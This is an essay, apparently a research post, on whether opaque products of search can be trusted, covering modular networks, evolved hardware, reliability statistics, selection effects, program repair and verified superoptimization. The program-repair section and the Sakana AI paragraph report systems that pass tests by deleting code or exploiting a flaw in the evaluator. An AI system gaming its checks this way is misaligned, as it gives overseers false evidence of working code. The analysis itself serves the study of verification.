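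| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers, median network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Penalizing connections therefore made the networks better at the task as well as more modular. Clune and colleagues also mapped the best networks they could find at each combination of modularity and connection penalty. Networks that performed the task perfectly appeared throughout the map, so selecting for performance alone did not push the search towards modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were modular, so penalizing connections pushed the search towards them.

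The result supports part of Flint's premise. When performance was the only score, none of the 50 trials separated the left inputs from the right ones, even though the task divides in two. But Flint had also written that any process that doesn't explicitly aim for comprehensibility will produce unwieldy artifacts by default. The connection cost didn't measure whether a person could understand the network, yet more than half of the trials that included it found the natural division. Flint's own guess about trees and bodies, that limited space in the genome favours subsystems, also describes a pressure toward separable parts that doesn't aim for comprehensibility.

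The experiment also favours modules, because the researchers chose a task that clearly divides in two. On another task, which required information from all eight pixels at once, penalizing connections still increased modularity, but to a lower level. A high modularity score also means only that the connections form clusters, not that anyone knows what each cluster does.

The way a search changes its candidates can affect whether the result has separable parts. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared ways of mutating the strength of a connection. Adding a random number, the usual method in simulations, led to modules only in special situations. Multiplying by a random number was much better at producing modules when the task itself had separate parts. Multiplication tends to leave a very weak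 connection weak, so unneeded connections can fade away, whereas addition keeps bringing them back. Gradient descent also adds an amount to each weight, but that amount isn't random, so this result gives only a weak reason to expect modules to be similarly rare in trained networks.

### The same picture from two networks

To isolate how a search affects an artifact's structure, one would compare two artifacts that do exactly the same thing but came from different searches. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small neural networks that each draw a single picture.

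Such a network takes the position of a point, including its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. Running it on every point produces the picture, which therefore records the network's output for every possible input. A researcher can also plot the responses of each unit inside the network as a picture and see how the final image is built up.

One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The site's software then made mutated copies of the networks that drew them, which could have new units and connections as well as different weights. The team trained another network by conventional gradient descent to produce exactly the same skull.

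The pictures inside the two networks were very different. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as having a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several disconnected pieces handle what should be one idea, each in a different context. It is entangled because pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. In an image generator, for example, the units that change someone's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The team compares this to a program full of copied and slightly altered code. The Picbreeder network came closer to the ideal of a *unified factored representation*, in which each idea appears once and separate ideas stay separate. When the team varied individual weights, networks of this kind were much better at changing one meaningful feature of a picture at a time.

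The difference may come from how Picbreeder networks grow, which resembles how Hora made watches. If an early network has a unit that makes the picture symmetrical, units added later can inherit the symmetry, so later changes build on something that already works. The conventional network had a fixed structure and one finished picture to match from the start.

Picbreeder is not a typical example of search, because visitors chose which pictures survived instead of an automatic score. But they judged the pictures and not the wiring of the networks that produced them, so the tidy structure arose without anyone selecting for it. This is stronger evidence against Flint's expectation than the connection-cost experiment, which encouraged one kind of tidiness by penalising connections. Picbreeder's method is less useful to an engineer, who usually has a particular target and can't wait for visitors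 to come across it.

Kumar and colleagues don't think gradient descent always produces fractured networks, and they expect evolutionary methods to produce them too when there is a single fixed goal. They hypothesize that this fracturing may also make large models worse at learning and at handling subjects with little training data, but their evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) takes up the hypothesis in a theoretical framework, in which two networks can give the same outputs on all observed data but different outputs once somebody intervenes on the underlying causes. It does not test whether this happens in large models.

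The skull is an unusual case for verification because both networks give the right colour at every point. Someone who had checked the whole picture could use either one, and the tangled structure would do no harm unless someone wanted to modify the network. Structure matters much more when a checker can examine only a small share of the possible inputs, as with the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues. Some of those networks also show that conventional training can produce parts with describable functions.

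### Strange chips and detectors

Some recent products of search are hard to understand even though they are parts of systems that engineers understand well. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton University and elsewhere used deep learning to design radio-frequency chips. Such chips contain metal structures that guide and combine signals. Engineers normally choose these structures from a stock of regular shapes and adjust the dimensions, but the team's search considered arbitrary shapes and used a neural network to predict how each candidate would behave. The resulting structures look almost random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said people cannot really understand them.

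However, engineers can state what signals should enter and leave each structure, and they can calculate its behaviour from its shape with the standard equations of electromagnetism, without explaining why the shape works. The same is true of an antenna that NASA engineers evolved for a spacecraft. Thompson's circuit was harder to check because the available simulations didn't include the effects it relied on.

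In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a search for new designs for gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. In simulations, the best designs outperformed the leading human ones, and some could observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times as large. The team worked out some of the physical ideas behind the best designs and published a collection of designs for others to investigate.

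Physicists already understood the lasers and mirrors in these detectors, but at first they could not explain why a particular arrangement of them worked so well. Flint calls this arrangement the glue. The detectors show that people can sometimes explain the glue afterwards, but also that search can produce a great deal of it from ordinary parts.

### Animals, trees and stories

Several readers of Flint's essay thought that animals were a better test of his premise than circuits. One noted that an animal has a tube for food with organs attached to it, bones for support, muscles that pull and a brain that does most of the computing. If this reader had known only that an animal is made of trillions of microscopic machines and that evolution produced it, they would have expected a "crazy mesh" that nobody could understand without tracing every piece. The reader suspected that animals have clearer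 structure because evolution changed and tested them over many rounds, and that a search that found a whole animal in one step might well have produced the mesh.

Another reader agreed only about the large organs, and said that anyone who tries to apply this knowledge, in medicine or nutrition for example, soon reaches things that nobody understands. This reader thought that much of medicine is trying treatments and keeping those that seem to help without doing much harm. Researchers have a vast amount of data about the structure of the brain, but in the reader's view it has hardly improved our practical understanding of the mind since the ancient Greeks. A third reader pointed out that people find the inside of a mammal much more intuitive than the inside of an oyster or a jellyfish.

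The biological literature gives some support to the view that artifacts produced by search have separable parts. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes eyes, hearts and livers as modules that recur across related species, often with surprisingly little change. The forum post *Book Review* discusses a textbook by Alon on the design principles of biological circuits. The reviewer had once agreed with a biologist who described organisms as a giant "spaghetti tower", and had expected trained neural networks to be equally unintelligible. The reviewer gave up this view over several years and names the textbook as a major reason.

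Flint's comparison with trees is weaker than it looks. He contrasted the centuries people have spent studying trees with the few years programmers needed to build search engines out of billions of lines of code. But he added in a footnote that trees are probably far more sophisticated than modern operating systems. If so, trees may be hard to understand because they are so complex, and a designed object of equal complexity might be just as hard to understand. The two skull networks are a fairer comparison because they do the same job.

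Another commenter told Flint that biological systems are highly modular at several scales, and expected deep learning to build fairly modular minds too, because a search can improve one module without upsetting the others. Flint agreed that search can produce modules, a significant retreat from his essay's statement that search "does not produce decomposable artifacts". But he replied that modules are only part of what makes an artifact comprehensible. People also need stories about how the whole divides up and what each piece does, or they are "left figuring it out from scratch". He gave the example of image-recognition networks, which researchers still had great difficulty taking apart even though they had found some modular structure in them. The brain is an older example, since people went for ages without knowing what it was for, as one of the readers who admired the orderliness of animals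 recalled.

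## How much can testing show about something nobody understands?

The number of tests an artifact has passed limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim from those tests, whether the artifact is simple or complex. Flint, however, accepted black-box testing for simple artifacts but not for complex ones.

### What a run of passes shows

Suppose an artifact fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will receive in use, and a tester tries it on *n* of those inputs, chosen at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, an artifact that fails on 1% of inputs has a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, of passing all of 300 tests.

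To turn this into a bound, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. One of Flint's commenters preferred a sorting network that had passed several million tests over a human sorter. Three million passes would support the claim that the network fails on fewer than one list in a million.

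The 95% describes the testing method. An artifact with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least one of the tests at least 95% of the time. That does not mean this particular artifact has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, and the difference matters a great deal when the artifact comes from a search.

For a machine that runs continuously, *n* counts hours of operation instead of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the civil airliner requirement as the most frequently quoted of this kind. It allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Setting 3/*n* equal to one in a billion gives 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one copy would have to run for about 340,000 years. A thousand copies would still need about 340 years, and a single failure during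 that time would leave the bound above the target.

The requirement is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, and an aircraft contains many critical systems. Regulators don't require the impossible test, and rely largely on evidence about how the makers developed the software.

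*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula but a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. The paper makes an exception for a system that receives only one input a day, which would take about 1.3 years to test to the same target if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. With so few inputs, the system can meet the target even if each one has a much higher chance of causing a failure. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs per second, and nobody can slow it down to make it easier to test.

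### What the calculation takes for granted

The bound holds only if the tests resemble later use. If the sorting networks that failed on consecutive integers were tested on random lists, the bound would be correct for a user who sorts random numbers. But a user who sorts ticket numbers, which are often consecutive, could get wrong answers from the same networks all the time.

The tests also have to be independent. A thousand hours of driving on one sunny road are not a thousand separate tests of a self-driving car, since whatever goes right in the first hour will probably go right in the others.

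The artifact also has to stay the same. When a test fails, the maker normally repairs the fault, but the repair may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a repair can make the system. The maker can be confident in the repair only after another long run without failures.

As testing goes on, repairs also improve reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failures of a command and control system during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with thousands of such faults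 can still fail every few years or more often.

Finally, testing requires a way to recognise wrong answers. Faster computers can now run far more simulated tests than in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini welcome this but observe that the doubt then shifts to the software that runs the tests and checks the outputs. If this software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a whole class of failures, running another billion tests with it doesn't remove that chance.

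### Why three copies are not enough

Engineers often get high reliability from unreliable parts by using several and taking a majority vote. With three independently written versions of a program, the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli consider a case in which each version has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If the failures are independent, the probability that a given pair fails together is 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs, or about once every 100 million hours at one run per second. Testers could check a one-in-a-million failure rate for each version in a reasonable time, so this approach seems to get around the problem.

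This estimate depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the same figures for the separate versions are compatible with a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Two electrical parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies are unlikely to burn out at the same moment, but two programmers can easily misread the same sentence in a specification.

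John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions can fail together even if the programmers never make the same mistake for the same reason. If one version fails on an input, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Trained networks seem at least as prone to failing together when they learn from the same examples. A vote among three of the sorting networks that couldn't handle consecutive integers probably wouldn't help with those lists.

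Testers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but joint failures must be so rare for the system to meet its target that measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Anyone who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

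Redundancy still helps. Experiments found that systems that vote among several versions are more reliable than single versions, though by much less than if the versions failed independently. An independent backup of a different kind can also lower the reliability that the software needs. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the plant needs. Showing that software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Flint's commenter made a similar proposal, which was to redesign any system in which one wrong output is catastrophic.

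### What people believed before the test

People judge a new aircraft by its tests, but also by who built it, what methods they used, and how similar aircraft have performed. Bayesian statistics is the natural way to include such knowledge, because an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful beliefs about a program's failure rate. If it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, this observer should put the chance that it runs for another *t* hours at

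*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After a billion hours without a failure, the chance of another billion without one is therefore only 50%. After 1,000 failure-free hours, a more realistic test, the chance of another million hours without a failure is about 0.1%.

An observer who is more confident before a test will also be more confident after it. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that for a 1,000-hour test to leave the observer believing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, the observer must have believed nearly all of that claim before the test. The test then adds almost nothing, and the claim depends on whatever justified the earlier belief.

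A method's record of success is some evidence that its next product will be reliable. Suppose that a company has used a method on *n* products, that all of them met their reliability targets, and that nobody had any earlier reason to expect this. The probability that the next one will succeed is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of falling short. Reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes. Even these probabilities are generous, because they depend on the new product being like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to measure how alike two software products are. A good record and a long test without failures together support a stronger claim than either does alone, but not a dramatically stronger one.

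In other branches of engineering, one test can cover many cases. Engineers can make a beam stronger than it needs to be and test it under a load heavier than it will carry. If it holds ten tonnes, it will hold nine. This inference doesn't work for software, since a program that handles the inputs 8 and 10 correctly may still fail on 9. Software failures come from particular combinations of events that nobody foresaw, and often no single kind of stress makes them more likely.

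This supports Flint's first step where the requirement is extreme, but it gives less support to his contrast between search and design. Both 1993 papers were about software that people had written and could read. If testing can't show that a trained network fails less than once in a billion hours, it can't show this for hand-written code either. Design has an advantage only if reading the code provides the missing confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the good practices of their day provided enough. They still held this view in their 2011 article, but they rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one fixed limit applies to all systems. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

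### Can better statistics close the gap?

Interest in the problem has returned because regulators want evidence about neural networks that nobody can interpret. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based only on a network's outputs. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the certificate covers. A statistical method would then estimate an upper limit on the network's failure rate under those conditions. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system, with the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours.

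The method, called RoMA, takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network assigns to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, the curve gives the probability of a value high enough to count as a failure, even if none of the copies produced one.

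The method can give a failure rate lower than 3/*n* because it uses how close the network came to failing, whereas the zero-failure bound counts only passes and failures. But it relies on an assumption about the extreme tail of the curve, where there are no observations. A statistical test on a few thousand values can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but it provides very little evidence about events that happen once in a billion.

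Levy and Perl report encouraging comparisons between RoMA's estimates and exact results. In one, which added typing errors to text, RoMA estimated that a language model would give a stable answer 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is impressive, especially because the values in such experiments often fail the test for normality. But the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

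A second step extends the result from single pictures to a whole category, such as pictures of pedestrians. It averages the scores of randomly chosen pictures and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to bound the error. For scores between 0 and 1, the usual form of the inequality requires about ln(100)/(2*m*<sup>2</sup>) pictures to get within a margin *m* with 99% confidence. A margin of one in a billion would take 2.3 billion billion pictures. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 billion tests at the same confidence, because it uses the fact that no test failed.

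Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for it. They also exclude deliberate attacks and any conditions outside the chosen range. They usefully separate the two decisions, which forces somebody to say publicly what failure rate is acceptable. A certificate of this kind could work well for modest targets, but at one in a billion the confidence would come more from the bell curve than from the tests.

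### An antenna that only had to be measured

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Each carried an antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary search. These antennas were the first computer-evolved hardware to fly in space, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011).

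The search scored each candidate antenna on its match to the radio's electronics and on its gain. A poor match reflects power back instead of sending it out, and gain measures how strongly the antenna sends and receives in a given direction. The team used two search methods that described the bent wire differently. They built the best antenna from each and found that both outperformed one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

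*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that NASA then changed the satellites' orbit while the first antennas were going through flight qualification. Instead of travelling far out above the equator, the satellites would circle much closer to Earth and pass over the poles, so the antennas had to work well in different directions. Hornby and colleagues adjusted the scoring and had new designs in less than a month. NASA built one of them, tested it and approved it for all three satellites.

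In *Space Technology 5*, the mission team's account of the results, Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas "were used extensively throughout the mission, and performed very well". They list better coverage, higher efficiency and easier construction among the evolved antennas' advantages over the conventional antenna on the other side of each satellite. The mission ended as planned after about three months.

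The flight is weak statistical evidence. Three satellites operated for 100 days, or 7,200 hours in all. Even if the antennas had been in use the whole time, a clean record would show only that they failed less than once in about 2,400 hours. Measurements on the ground gave the engineers good reason to trust the antennas before launch.

Those measurements could verify the antenna because its job was simple. It had to match the electronics at the frequencies in use and send enough power in the required directions, and instruments can measure both. Unlike software test results, these measurements also vary smoothly. A small wire antenna that works well at 50 and 52 degrees above the horizon will not have a blind spot at 51, so each measurement also covers the directions nearby. The range of conditions was limited too, since the engineers knew the orbit, the satellite and the radio, and could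 reproduce the shaking of a launch and the temperatures of space in a laboratory.

The search also avoided one weakness of Thompson's circuit, which had evolved on a single chip at a nearly constant temperature. According to the notes in the bibliographic record of Hornby and colleagues' paper, the search made random changes to each candidate to imitate manufacturing errors, and used the worst of the resulting scores. A design that worked only with perfectly bent wire would therefore have scored badly.

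So the antenna shows that people can sometimes trust an opaque product of search, although it is a fairly simple case, which Flint's argument allows for. The engineers didn't have to explain why each bend was where it was, but they did need to know from physics that an antenna's response varies smoothly with direction. Without that knowledge, a finite set of measurements would have left infinitely many directions unchecked, like the untried lists in Flint's sorting example.

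### The same test after a search

A test score usually tells less about an artifact that somebody found by searching for high scores. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the candidates are correct, that correct candidates always pass the test, and that a wrong one passes with probability *q*. Out of *N* candidates, *rN* are correct and pass, while (1 − *r*)*qN* are wrong and pass anyway. The share of passing candidates that are correct is therefore

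*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

Take a very good test, which only one wrong candidate in a million passes.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Share of passing candidates that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

Suppose a wrong program has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test. A competent programmer who writes a sorting routine may well have an even chance of getting it right the first time, so if the routine passes, it is almost certainly correct. A search that tries a trillion programs, of which 1,000 are correct, will also find about a million wrong ones that pass the same test. A program picked at random from those that pass will almost always be wrong.

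Real searches don't pick candidates blindly, and this affects both *r* and *q*. A search that gets useful hints along the way, as in Simon's example of the burglar, can reach correct solutions far more often than a blind one, which raises *r*. But a search that keeps adjusting wrong candidates until they pass also raises *q*. The formula identifies the quantities that matter but can't predict how a particular search will turn out.

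### Patches that passed

An automatic program repair system starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It tries many small changes to the code and keeps a change, called a patch, if the program then passes every test. The best-known early system, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 faults in large programs that people use.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They first checked whether the patched programs gave the right outputs on the original tests, and then whether the patches removed the faults.

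| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults tried | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Faults reportedly fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Faults with a patch that gave the right outputs on the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Faults with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of the losses between the second and third rows came from careless checking. Some tests checked only whether the program ended with the code that means "no error" and ignored its output, so a patch could pass by making the program stop early.

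The remaining patches did pass the tests, but most were still wrong. Of GenProg's 110 patches in this group, 104 amounted to deleting something, such as a line of code or everything after a certain point in a function. If a feature crashes and few tests use it, removing the feature is an easy way to pass. Some patches removed security checks and opened the program to attack. Qi and colleagues built their own system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three faults and passing patches for 27, as many as the best of the other systems.

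They then corrected the checks, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the faults where it had gone wrong. This time it produced no patches. Better tests had ruled out the wrong patches but couldn't create correct ones, and for most of these faults GenProg may not have been able to make a correct patch. If so, *r* in the formula was zero, and any patch that passed had to be wrong. The set of faults was also harder than it looked, because 36 of the 105 were really deliberate changes to what a program did.

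Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured the proportions for two newer systems on the other 69 faults. Correct patches were very rare, with no more than four for any fault and none for 45 of them. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. The exception was php, a programming language, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the study. For php, passing patches were only tens of times as common as correct ones.

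They also gave the systems more kinds of changes to try. The possible patches then included correct ones for more faults, but the systems often found fewer correct patches. The larger search took longer and turned up more wrong patches that passed the tests, any of which could appear before the correct one.

Information from outside the tests helped. One system, Prophet, had learned from a large collection of successful human repairs and first tried the changes that most resembled them. Its normal search could reach a correct patch for 19 faults, and for 15 of these the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The other system, SPR, ordered its candidates by hand-written rules, and its first passing patch was correct for 11. Neither system understood the program in Flint's sense. Favouring changes that looked like good repairs was enough to raise *r* among the candidates tried first.

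### What fresh tests restore

The usual remedy for selection is to hold some tests back. The search never uses them, and the tester runs them only once, on the final artifact. Since these tests did not influence the choice of artifact, the zero-failure bound applies again. If a patch passes 3,000 held-out tests drawn from real use, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, however many other patches the search discarded.

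The protection weakens if people reuse the tests. Suppose a team tries 1,000 finished candidates on the same held-out tests and keeps one that passes them all. Each bad candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing, so as many as 50 could pass on average. The team can correct for this by limiting to 5% the chance that even one bad candidate passes. With *k* candidates, this means setting *k*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which changes the bound from 3/*n* to about ln(20*k*)/*n*. For 1,000 candidates it is 9.9/*n*, and for a billion it is 23.7/*n*. Choosing among a billion candidates therefore takes only about eight times as many tests as checking one.

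The same reasoning can also cover tests that the search did use, if one counts every artifact the search could have produced. Thompson's circuit came from strings of 1,800 bits, so there were 2<sup>1800</sup> possibilities, and the bound is about 1,250/*n*. Reaching the same bound takes over 400 times as many tests as for a single circuit chosen in advance, but that is still feasible on a fast circuit. A large neural network has billions of weights, so this method would require far more tests than anyone could run, and held-out tests are the practical choice.

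Held-out tests offer no protection against a fault in the checking itself. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks run. Some of the speed-ups were very large, but users who ran the code soon found that something was wrong. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation program handled memory, which let some of the code avoid the check for correct results. For code like this, *q* is 1, and it will pass on any number of fresh inputs if the same program does the checking. Selection makes such flaws much more dangerous than in testing a hand-written program, because code that skips the work is very fast, and the search rewarded speed.

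## Can a proof or an exhaustive check take the place of understanding?

Testing cannot cover every case when an artifact has more possible inputs than anyone can try. One of Flint's commenters suggested relying on a formal proof instead, meaning a derivation in which a machine can check every step. If a sorting program comes with a formal proof that it sorts, the recipient can be sure, without understanding the program, that it works. The commenter limited this to problems with a formal criterion of success, and was unsure how well Flint's own approach would work on other problems.

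### Sixteen cases that cover every list

In the simplest example, a short series of tests amounts to a proof. A *comparator network* is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the first is larger. Computer scientists usually call it a sorting network, and it is unrelated to neural networks. These five steps sort any list of four numbers: (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3). Given 30, 10, 40, 20, the first two steps produce 10, 30, 20, 40. The next two change nothing, and the last swaps 30 and 20 to give 10, 20, 30, 40.

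Sixteen tests are enough to show that these steps sort every list of four numbers, even though there are infinitely many such lists. By the *zero-one principle*, a comparator network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s of a given length sorts every list of that length, and there are only 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 such sequences of length four.

Removing the last step shows why. The list above then comes out as 10, 30, 20, 40, with 30 wrongly ahead of 20. Replacing every number in the original list that is at least 30 with a 1 and every smaller number with a 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, though it can make them equal, and swapping equal digits has no effect. Each step therefore does to the digits what it did to the numbers, and the output is 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order. The same method turns any failure on numbers into a failure on 0s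 and 1s, so if all sixteen sequences come out in order, no list of four numbers can fail.

The inputs 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010 reveal the missing step, while the other twelve sequences come out in order. The clearest example is 0101, because the first four steps leave it unchanged.

With 32 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion sequences of 0s and 1s, which a computer that checks a billion per second can finish in about four seconds. Without the zero-one principle, it would have to try about 10<sup>35</sup> orderings. Even with the principle, the same computer would need 585 years for 64 inputs. A tester can't safely skip any unsorted sequence, because for each one there is a comparator network that fails on it and sorts all the others.

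A network with separable parts is far easier to check. Suppose the 64-input network consists of two 32-input sorters and a merger that combines their outputs. Each sorter takes about four seconds to check. The merger only ever receives two halves that are already in order, and an ordered half of 32 digits has just 33 possible forms, so checking the merger takes only 33 × 33 = 1,089 cases. The whole check takes about nine seconds instead of 585 years. Flint was right that a division into parts can make checking possible, but the checker here only has to know where one part ends and the next begins, not why the merger works.

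Small sorting networks can be checked exhaustively. In 1995 an evolutionary search by Hugues Juillé found a 13-input network with 45 comparators, one fewer than the best then known. Testing such a network on all 8,192 sequences of 13 zeros and ones is enough to establish that it sorts any input, whether or not anyone can explain the arrangement of its comparators.

The principle holds because a comparator network can only compare numbers and move them. It has no counterpart for an arbitrary neural network, which multiplies and adds, so changing a 41 to a 42 can affect everything that follows. The neural networks of Gatmiry and colleagues could receive about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> different lists, and nobody knows of a small set that could stand for the rest. Solvers can prove certain facts about small neural networks, including some meant for aircraft, but they must work through each network's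 own arithmetic.

### Short programs that a search found

A *superoptimizer* searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same job as an existing one. Massalin introduced the name in *Superoptimizer* (1987), with a program that tried every short sequence of machine instructions in turn. One task was to return 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A programmer would normally write comparisons and jumps, but the search found four arithmetic instructions that need neither:

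1. Double the number. The bit that marks its sign overflows into the carry, a spare bit that later instructions can use.
2. Subtract a second register and the carry from that same register, which leaves −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the doubled number and the carry from zero, which sets the carry again unless both were zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

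The last step gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive one, and 0 + 0 = 0 for zero. A reader can follow this once someone spells it out, but few people would have thought of it. Massalin's program mostly compared candidates with the original by running both on test inputs, because a full logical comparison took too long.

Later superoptimizers include the logical comparison. In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken described STOKE, which makes random changes to a program and favours versions that are fast and pass a set of tests. A solver then treats every bit of the input as an unknown and looks for an input on which a promising version differs from the original program. If it finds one, STOKE adds that input to the tests and continues. If it shows that none exists, the two programs are equivalent on all inputs. For a multiplication routine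 used in encryption, STOKE found code that was 16 lines shorter than a leading compiler's output and 1.6 times as fast.

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper et al., 2023) uses random search to find fast cryptographic code and checks the results with a program that has itself been verified with a proof checker. On some Intel processors, the search produced the fastest known code for the arithmetic used in a common web encryption standard and in Bitcoin.

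The best-known machine-found sorting routines come from AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues described in *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). AlphaDev builds a routine one instruction at a time and is scored on whether the routine sorts a set of test lists and on how short or fast it is. Its routine for three numbers had 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. The routines became part of a widely used standard library for the programming language C++.

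For routines this small, tests can again prove correctness. A routine that only compares and moves its inputs behaves the same way on any two lists whose numbers are in the same relative order, so it sorts every list of a given length if it sorts one example of each possible order. Counting ties, three numbers have 13 possible orders (six with no ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three equal), and five numbers have 541.

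Testing AlphaDev's sorting routines only on sequences of 0s and 1s would not be enough. Their instructions don't have to form compare-and-swap steps, so a faulty routine might fail only on three different values in a particular order, which a sequence of 0s and 1s can't contain. Choosing the right tests requires knowing what each instruction can do, but not why the routine combines the instructions as it does.

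Other researchers soon improved on the results. Cassio Neri published *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev* in 2023. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025), Ullrich and Hack used a more conventional search and showed that a routine for sorting four numbers needs at least 20 instructions of the kinds they allowed, not counting loads and stores. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Expanding the formulas and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones is enough to verify the method for all of the infinitely many such matrices.

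### What a proof checker does

Most programs are too large for these shortcuts, so someone has to supply a proof. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people normally leave it to software.

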